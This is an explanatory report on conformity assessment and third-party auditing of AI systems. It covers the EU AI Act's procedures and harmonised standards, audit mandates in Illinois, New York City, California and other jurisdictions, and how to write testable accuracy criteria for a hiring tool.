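A program that looks for fractures in X-rays is a medical device. For all but the lowest-risk devices, EU medical-device law already requires a notified body to assess the product before sale. Article 43(3) adds the AI Act's requirements to that assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't go through a second one. The notified body gets the same access to data and models, and the same power to run tests, as under Annex VII.

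The July 2026 amendment rewrote this paragraph. The notified body must now also assess the quality management system that Article 17 requires and keep it under surveillance. The manufacturer may build the AI procedures into its existing quality system for medical devices. Notified bodies designated under product law may carry out the AI assessment immediately if their designation covered certain tests of independence and competence. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

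Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. Toy-safety law allows this, but medical-device law does not for devices that need a notified body. The amended text confirms that a manufacturer can still use this option when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of Section 2. AI in a toy counts as high-risk only if the toy belongs to a class for which the law requires third-party assessment, yet the manufacturer may then be able to avoid that assessment.

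Some systems fall under both annexes. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is listed in Annex III, under which the provider would assess its own system, but it may also be a medical device. Under the amendment, the product procedure applies in such cases, so if the software needs a notified body as a medical device, a notified body will also assess its AI.

The same amendment narrowed the AI Act's reach over products in three ways:

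- AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Machinery has left the list of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply on top of it.

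The last of these could still change what a notified body checks in a medical device.

### The presumption of conformity

The requirements in Section 2 are broad, and a provider that must judge its own compliance takes a legal risk. Harmonised standards reduce that risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications, and three recognised European organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) develop them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

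The presumption of conformity has three limits. It covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on data quality creates no presumption about human oversight. An authority can rebut it with evidence that the system breaks the law. Following a standard is also voluntary, but a provider that uses its own methods has to describe them in the technical file and be ready to defend them.

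Standards that have not been harmonised under EU law don't give a presumption of conformity with the Act, however good they are. A provider can include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system in its file as evidence, but no authority has to presume conformity from it.

Article 42 contains narrower shortcuts. If the provider of the hiring tool trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting where employers will use it, authorities presume that it meets the data requirement in Article 10(4). They also presume that a system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can now also satisfy these requirements.

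If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself. These carry the same presumption. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- they deal insufficiently with fundamental rights;
- they do not match the request.

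The Commission must also not have cited a standard on the subject in the Official Journal, nor expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

Common specifications constrain providers more than standards do, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. They are also temporary, since the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard covering the same requirements. The missed deadlines seem to satisfy one of the four conditions for adopting them, but the last condition prevents the Commission from acting as long as the standards bodies can credibly promise a text soon. Article 41 is therefore a weak remedy when the standards bodies are slow rather than failing outright.

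### Late standards and new dates

The standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025. The newsletter adamleonsmith reported that CEN-CENELEC expected adoption in 2026, while the Act's duties for Annex III systems were still due to begin in August 2026. Providers would have had to comply before they could read the standards, and national authorities were also late in setting up their arrangements.

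The EU responded with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Accounts give different dates for its adoption, probably because the process had several steps. According to the official text, the Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

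| Systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the remaining standards are ready. Without those standards, the provider of the hiring tool would still assess itself but would have no presumption of conformity, and the stadium company would need a notified body.

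The postponement covers the rules on classification, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers. It doesn't cover Articles 40 to 49, which contain the assessment procedures, so these formally apply already. They have little practical effect while no system is legally high-risk, but providers and certifiers can use them to practise assessments.

Systems already on the market get further relief. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after the deadline without any assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exception expires only for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, including improvements. Few software companies will want to leave a product unchanged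 for long, so the number of exempt systems should fall over time, but a private employer could keep using an unassessed tool for years.

### EN 18286, the first standard with the presumption

CEN and CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286:2026 at the end of July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, when the decision appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission had requested standards in May 2023, so the first took about three years and five months to gain legal effect.

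The standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and gives guidance on how to define the system, put it into practice and maintain it. It applies to every sector and is mainly for companies that place high-risk systems on the market. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the drafters designed it to address the whole of Article 17. That article requires written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen matters, including:

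- how the provider will comply with the Act and manage changes to its systems;
- how it designs, tests and validates them, and how often it tests;
- how it collects, labels, stores and analyses data;
- how it manages risks, monitors systems after sale and reports serious incidents;
- who in the company is accountable for each of these tasks.

For the hiring tool, this could mean a written rule against releasing a new version before running the bias tests, a named manager who signs the results, and a record of each release. If the provider follows EN 18286, a market surveillance authority must start by presuming that these arrangements satisfy Article 17. It does not have to presume that the rankings are accurate or fair, because those properties fall under Section 2.

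The Act doesn't require a certificate for EN 18286 either. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system against the standard. A notified body can use the same standard in the Annex VII procedure, so a buyer can't tell from "conforms to EN 18286" alone whether the provider or a notified body did the checking.

It made sense for a standard on procedures to come first. All providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, and every conformity assessment procedure includes a check of it, including the one for medical devices since the July amendment, so one standard can serve them all. Procedures are also easier to agree on. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor can verify that a company tests for bias before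 each release, whether it makes hiring tools or X-ray software. A standard on accuracy would have to account for the differences between such products, because an acceptable error rate for hiring tools cannot be used to set one for X-ray software.

Because of this order of work, the presumption of conformity so far covers only what the provider does, not what the system does to applicants. CEN-CENELEC present EN 18286 as one of a suite of related standards, and its practical value will depend heavily on the others. EN 18286 does not free the stadium company from using a notified body, because Article 43 allows that only with standards that cover Section 2.

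The Act does not clearly extend the presumption of conformity to Article 17, because Article 40(1) attaches it to the requirements in Section 2 and Article 17 is in Section 3. This looks like a drafting error, since the July amendment refers to a presumption for both sections and the Commission has cited the standard. A court would probably treat it as one, though providers would be safer if the legislature corrected it.

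### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model that other companies build into their products, does not go through the Article 43 procedure. Its provider must draw up technical documentation and meet other duties, but does not sign an EU declaration of conformity or put a CE mark on the model. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the documentation must include evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing the provider has done.

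Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for these models, but none exists. Their providers can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the industry and others in 2025. A provider that follows a code the Commission has assessed as adequate may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The European Union's amendment states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. A developer can therefore cite its signature as evidence, but an authority that doubts its compliance does not have to rebut a presumption. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal legal act, so the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether they are adequate.

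Many hiring tools run on a general-purpose model from another company. The tool's provider is still responsible for the conformity assessment and can't pass that duty to the model's developer. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will supply. If the developer won't explain how it trained the model, the provider can still test how the tool ranks applicants, but it will struggle to complete the parts of the technical file on training data.

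## Audit mandates and incentives outside the EU

Few laws outside the EU require companies to hire outside assessors for their AI systems. New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor examine hiring tools for bias every year, and Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Most other schemes approve or study assessors but don't require companies to hire them. Companies may still want a certificate to help them in court, or to win a contract or get insurance.

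### Illinois: an annual audit of frontier developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

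The audit centres on the developer's frontier AI framework, a public document in which the company describes how it manages these risks. The Act lists ten subjects for the framework, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. From 1 January 2028 the developer must publish and follow a framework and retain an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to comply with the audit duty.

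The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements about risk;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have the power to do their job;
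- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to delay release if the score passes 60 on a scale the company designed. The auditor can establish whether the company ran the test and respected the limit. If 60 is far too high, the auditor can still correctly report full compliance. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk slightly widens what the auditor checks, because the auditor may need to use test results to verify a claim about how well a safeguard performs.

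The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted ones, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

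The state also receives the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The Act exempts full reports from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some of them. The developer must keep the original for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. But the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue based on the copy the developer redacted.

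Only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A critical audit report does not by itself stop the company from releasing a model.

Punishing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. The Act partly counters this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Competitors, journalists and customers can then see when a company weakens its commitments. Whether this deters companies from weakening them will depend on how much those readers care and how specific the original commitments were.

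### Twice-yearly audits in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed more frequent federal audits in the Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft meant to gather comments before the sponsors introduced a bill.

Under the draft, a large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these organisations, receive their results and refer possible violations to the US attorney general. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also covers the federal draft. It reports that the IVO would check compliance and assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards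 are adequate. An IVO could therefore object to the threshold of 60 in the earlier example, which an Illinois auditor would have no duty to question, but it would still need some basis for judging what is adequate.

The draft would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its scope and timing, such a clause could displace the Illinois mandate before the first audit. The Illinois Act itself requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal rules whose audit and reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent, and developers may then comply with those rules instead. Similarly, another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer's safety protocol as sufficient if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted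 under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

On 23 July Obernolte and five original cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The act would require independent audits, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). A month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). OpenAI supports the audit requirement, according to *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News). But the twice-yearly audits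 were still only a proposal on 17 September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached the House floor.

### New York City: what happened after a mandate

New York City has enforced a third-party audit requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023, although DLA Piper calls the Illinois Act the only US AI law with one. The New York law applies directly to the running example. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

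The city's rules require the auditor of a tool that selects candidates to calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by that of the most-selected group. In the earlier example, where the tool shortlisted 20 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women, this "impact ratio" is 0.7 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

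For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. An auditor who follows the rules can therefore miss the differences that matter most to applicants. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The rates are 52 and 48 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.92, close to parity. But if the recruiter interviews only the top twenty, and these are 15 men and 5 women, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

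Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether employers comply by having 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only to software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. An employer whose recruiters say they weigh the score equally with the CV can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders cannot check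 that conclusion, so they cannot tell whether a missing report indicates a violation or a lawful exemption. The study's title refers to this problem.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) examined the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to test the complaints process, three quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

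The two investigations support each other. The students could not tell violations from exemptions, while the Comptroller's auditors looked more closely and found problems the regulator had missed. Neither investigation measured whether audited tools treat applicants more fairly, so the law's effect on hiring is still unknown.

Employers also had an incentive not to publish poor results. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer with a poor result might reasonably prefer to risk the fine. A better version of the law would require every employer that uses screening software to register it, even if the employer claims an exemption, so inspectors would have a list to start from.

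### California: from certified products to audited controls

California has taken the opposite route and will approve assessors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported.

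SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Legislators replaced its contents with an ambitious scheme for certifying AI, which they then weakened in stages. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the successive versions.

| Version | Task of the private body | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Certify AI models and applications under a risk plan submitted to the attorney general | A certificate is an affirmative defence |
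| Later amendment | The same | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| June 2026 | Assess whether systems substantially exceed the legal minimum and achieve "demonstrable outcomes" | No special protection |
| Enacted text | Show expertise in assessing AI risks; the audits the law defines cover internal controls | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The changes in the right-hand column matter most to people injured by an AI system. With an affirmative defence, the developer could defeat a claim by proving that the product had a certificate at the time. A presumption would have been weaker, because the injured person could have overturned the court's initial assumption that the developer took reasonable care, for example with evidence that the developer ignored reports of the same fault. Under the enacted text, the court weighs an audit that followed an identified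 standard along with the other evidence. This is the best of the three rules, because the court doesn't have to side with a developer whose certificate was based on poor criteria.

The middle column shows a second retreat, from verifying a system's safety to assessing internal controls. The June version defined an advanced safety standard as one under which a system "achieves demonstrable outcomes" that promote safety, efficacy, reliability and security. An IVO had to be able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. In July the bill's author accepted committee amendments that based the minimum standard on the design and effectiveness of internal controls. A later draft still defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether a system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law. Legislators removed that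 wording before the bill passed, and a covered AI audit now assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance with state law.

If state law prohibited the hiring tool from disadvantaging women, an auditor working under the deleted definition would have had to find out whether it did. Under the enacted definition, the auditor can instead check whether the provider has a procedure for detecting such a disadvantage and follows it. An auditor might well rerun the provider's tests to see whether the procedure works, but the definition doesn't require it.

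SB 813 keeps some elements of the earlier plan. To become an IVO, an auditor must demonstrate expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying metrics for doing so, and its application must list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The state will therefore select IVOs partly for their ability to measure systems, even though the audits the law defines examine controls. A company could still hire an IVO to test its product's behaviour, since the law doesn't prohibit this.

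The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. The register under AB 1405 is due a year later, after which unregistered persons may not carry out covered audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes this as a ban on any AI audit by an unregistered person. Xinhua describes a narrower ban, in which AB 1405 uses SB 813's definition of a covered audit. If Xinhua is right, a laboratory that only measures how a hiring tool ranks men and women would probably not need to register.

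California may still require developers to hire these auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed four bills from which legislators had removed audit requirements, including the one that became the state's frontier AI law. AB 1018, which was still waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026, would require developers of tools for "consequential decisions" to hire independent auditors. This requirement could cover hiring tools.

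### Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how it could license IVOs. The law, which the governor signed in April 2026, assigns the study to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

Connecticut will test the model in a pilot programme. The programme first appeared in a broad technology law, Public Act 26-15, and the governor's office announced the signing on 2 June in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). A second bill, HB 5222, replaced that version with a similar one. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists the bill as Public Act 26-100. The new provisions take effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. The Department of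 Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and AI companies choose whether to use them.

The pilot puts more emphasis on results than California's law does. According to the bill analysis by OLR (2026), the legislature's research office, a would-be verifier must name the harms it intends to prevent. For each risk it must propose:

1. a definition of the acceptable level of risk;
2. measurable indicators;
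3. a target for each indicator, with the data behind it;
4. a method for checking that verified models continue to meet the targets.

A verifier of hiring tools might propose that women's shortlisting rate stay above 0.9 times men's, measured every three months on real applications. The verifier would also need a procedure for reassessing a tool after a material change to its training data or intended use.

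In Connecticut, the applicant proposes the acceptable level of risk, and the department approves or rejects the application. If two verifiers of hiring tools propose ratios of 0.9 and 0.7, the department could approve both, and a provider could choose the easier one. Under Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, government would set the acceptable level of risk. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model and sponsored SB 813, overstates the state's role when it describes Connecticut as a system in which the state sets the safety goals.

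The department can revoke a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. This gives verifiers a reason to avoid lenient targets, as long as someone notices the harm and traces it to the model.

A verified company can show its verification to the court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage and the claim concerns a risk that the state approved the verifier to assess. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. A woman who loses a job opportunity because of a biased ranking has probably suffered neither personal injury nor property damage in the law's sense, so verification would do little to help the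 provider of a hiring tool in a discrimination case.

The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, fifteen months after it starts. That may be long enough to see whether companies take part, but it is very little time to approve verifiers, verify models and observe whether harm decreases.

### Legal protection for following a standard

Some laws reward a company for following a named standard, even if no outsider has checked that it does. Ohio passed such a law for cybersecurity in 2018. If criminals steal customers' data and the customers sue, the company can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 series.

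The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, applies a similar idea to AI. A company that discovers a violation through its own internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act named ISO/IEC 42001 alongside the NIST framework.

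None of these provisions requires a certificate. A provider could document its own compliance and present the records in court, but an accredited certificate is easier to explain to a judge and harder to dismiss as self-serving. A safe harbour can therefore create demand for certification without mentioning it. However, these frameworks mainly describe how to manage risk, so following one may protect a provider in court even if its tool ranks women too low.

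The Texas defence is also of limited use for hiring tools. The Act prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. A provider that never intended to discriminate would therefore seldom need the defence, and the defence does not protect it against claims under federal employment law.

### Requirements from customers and insurers

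A large customer can make a certificate compulsory for its suppliers without legislation. Microsoft, for example, has written ISO/IEC 42001 into its supplier assurance programme for AI services that it classes as sensitive. A supplier that wants such a contract has to get certified, and losing the contract can cost it far more than the fines in New York or Illinois. A hiring-tool provider might pay for a management system to keep a customer worth €300,000 a year, even if it would never have done so to avoid a $1,500 fine.

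Buyers favour ISO/IEC 42001 because it suits many kinds of supplier and saves buyers from writing their own audit programme. The certificate doesn't cover how a hiring tool ranks candidates, so an employer could ask for more in the same contract, such as shortlisting rates by sex for its own vacancies or the right to have each new version tested by a laboratory.

Governments also set conditions on the AI they buy. StateScoop reports that California has begun to require AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and civil rights violations. Disclosures under the frontier laws might also affect private buyers. DLA Piper leaves open whether the published Illinois audit reports will affect companies that build products on the audited models. The provider of a hiring tool could read the report on its model's developer, but the provider would learn little about how the model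 treats job applicants because the audit concerns catastrophic risks.

Insurance becomes a stronger incentive to get AI systems assessed as ordinary policies stop covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A company whose insurer adopts them has to carry the risk itself or buy special cover, and the seller of that cover can demand an assessment first.

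The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has published a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance. Armilla, a Canadian firm that sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model's performance before the policy begins and covers losses if that performance later deteriorates. For example, a customer could have a claim if a tool's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent.

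An insurer that expects to pay for failures has a better reason to test thoroughly than a certifier that collects the same fee whether or not the system fails. But the insurer cares about harms that lead to claims. Rejected applicants who never learn how a hiring tool ranked them don't sue, so an insurer may regard an unfair tool as a good risk. Insurance conditions are therefore more promising for visible losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that promises customers refunds they aren't entitled to.

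### Vietnam and South Korea

Vietnam has made certification compulsory for some high-risk AI systems. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before the systems go into use. The Prime Minister decides which of these systems need a certificate from a registered or recognised conformity assessment body. For the rest, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body.

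The law's structure resembles the EU's. The government can move a type of system from self-assessment to certification by changing a list, much as the Commission can under Article 43(6) of the EU's Act. A hiring-tool provider would therefore have to check both whether its product counts as high-risk and whether the list requires a certificate for it. Systems already operating when the law took effect generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have six months longer.

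South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves certification voluntary. The Act treats AI that makes or strongly influences hiring decisions as "high-impact", so its providers have compulsory duties on risk management, explanation and human oversight. But Article 30 only requires them to "endeavour" to obtain verification or certification before they offer the AI, so they can lawfully sell it without a certificate.

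The same article gives the provider a commercial reason to apply, because public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to certified or verified products. This preference could matter almost as much as a mandate to a company that sells to ministries and public hospitals, but a company that sells only to private employers can ignore it. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, already offers voluntary certification of trustworthy AI.

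Neither Vietnam's nor South Korea's law sets a maximum difference between the rates at which a hiring tool shortlists men and women, so what a certificate shows about the tool's behaviour will depend on the technical standards that certifiers use. China, by contrast, has numerical pass marks for some tests of generative AI.

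## Writing requirements a certifier can check

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". A certifier can measure how well the hiring tool ranks applicants, but can't tell from those words whether the result is good enough. Somebody first has to write a criterion, a requirement specific enough that two competent certifiers who test the same tool should reach the same decision.

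### From a legal phrase to a criterion

Suppose the provider sells its tool to Irish employers that recruit customer-service staff. A criterion for the tool's accuracy has to fix five things.

| Element | A possible choice for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists. An applicant counts as qualified if two recruiters, who read the CV separately and don't see the tool's score, both say so |
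| Population | People who applied for customer-service jobs in Ireland in the past year |
| Operating conditions | The version on sale, at its default settings, shortlisting 80 of every 400 applicants |
| Threshold | At least 80 per cent |
| Confidence | The lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval must reach the threshold |

If a requirement doesn't specify a metric, the provider can pick one that makes the tool look good. If 40 of 400 applicants are qualified, a tool that rejects everyone is right 360 times, so it is 90 per cent accurate in the everyday sense.

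The population a threshold applies to matters because an average can hide poor results for one group. Suppose 34 of the 40 qualified applicants are under fifty and 6 are fifty or older. If the tool shortlists 30 of the younger applicants and 2 of the older ones, it finds 32 of 40, or 80 per cent, but misses two thirds of the older ones. A criterion meant to protect older applicants has to apply the threshold to each age group separately.

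If the requirement doesn't specify the operating conditions, the provider can choose the length of the shortlist. A shortlist of 200 would include about half of the qualified applicants even if the tool picked names at random. A good result with 80 names is also weak evidence of how well the tool works for a recruiter who reads only the top 20.

Without a threshold, a certifier can't tell whether a result of 74 per cent passes. One way to set the threshold is to measure what share of qualified applicants recruiters find without the tool. If they find 75 per cent by reading every CV, a threshold of 80 per cent requires the tool to do better, while a threshold of 70 per cent lets employers miss a few more good applicants in exchange for speed. Someone still has to decide whether the extra speed justifies missing those applicants.

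The confidence requirement accounts for chance in the test results. If the tool finds 32 of 40 qualified applicants, its true rate could plausibly be from about 65 to 90 per cent. The tool would fail the criterion in the table because the lower end of that range is below 80 per cent. It would pass a criterion that failed tools only when the whole range lay below 80. Choosing the first rule over the second shifts the risk of an uncertain result from applicants to the provider, so the choice is partly a decision about whose interests come first.

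AI adds a further difficulty because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) suggests that standards should define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. Two laboratories testing the hiring tool could get different lists of 80 names, but their figures for the share of qualified applicants would have to agree within a stated margin.

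The European Commission judges draft standards for the AI Act against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests must be reproducible, and the requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. The last condition fits a criterion like the one above better than it fits a quality management standard such as EN 18286. When officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

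### Controls and tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover all of the Act's requirements, of which accuracy is only one. It groups the duties on high-risk systems under 11 headings, splits these into 48 smaller requirements, and draws on standards, an auditors' manual and research papers to identify 66 ways of checking them.

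Each check is either a control or a test. Controls concern how people develop and run the system, including documents, responsibilities and safeguards. Tests measure the system's behaviour or properties. Buscemi and colleagues also label each check with the part of the lifecycle it examines: the data, the model, the processes or the final product. Applied to the hiring tool, their scheme would include checks like these:

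| Part of the lifecycle | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The provider logs every change to the training CVs | Look for groups that hardly appear in the CVs |
| Model | The provider keeps a standard description of the model up to date | Compare the tool's stated confidence with its results |
| Processes | A chart names the person responsible for each task | Expose the tool to extreme loads and unusual CVs |
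| Final product | A recruiter can override the ranking | Monitor the tool in use for anomalies |

The scheme helps a certifier find gaps, such as when there is extensive documentation of the provider's processes but nobody has examined the finished product. But 53 of the 66 checks are controls and only 13 are tests, and an assessor could complete some of the tests by reading a report. For example, to check red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, the assessor examines whether such testing takes place.

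The scheme's only check under accuracy is calibration, which means that of the applicants to whom the tool gives a 70 per cent chance of being qualified, about 70 per cent should be. A calibrated tool can still be useless. If 40 of 400 applicants are qualified and the tool gives every applicant a 10 per cent chance, it is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them. Elsewhere the scheme includes a check that the provider has compiled evidence of performance, again without a threshold.

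Buscemi and colleagues expect others to add metrics for particular fields to their scheme. They worked with the Swedish manufacturer Scania to try it on a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. They report some finished work, such as trials with simulated attacks, but for other items, including the detection rate, they only state what evidence the developers should provide. Under fairness, they recorded that the attack data were balanced, which has nothing to do with discrimination against people. The case shows that an assessor can fill in the scheme for a real product, but it doesn't show that the product is accurate enough.

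### A trial with thresholds

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) compares a system's results with pass marks. The system recognises facial emotions for RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam watches the viewer and the plot of a film changes with the viewer's expression. The assessment used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which is a detailed questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It covered only reliability and fairness, and left out other medium-risk subjects for lack of time.

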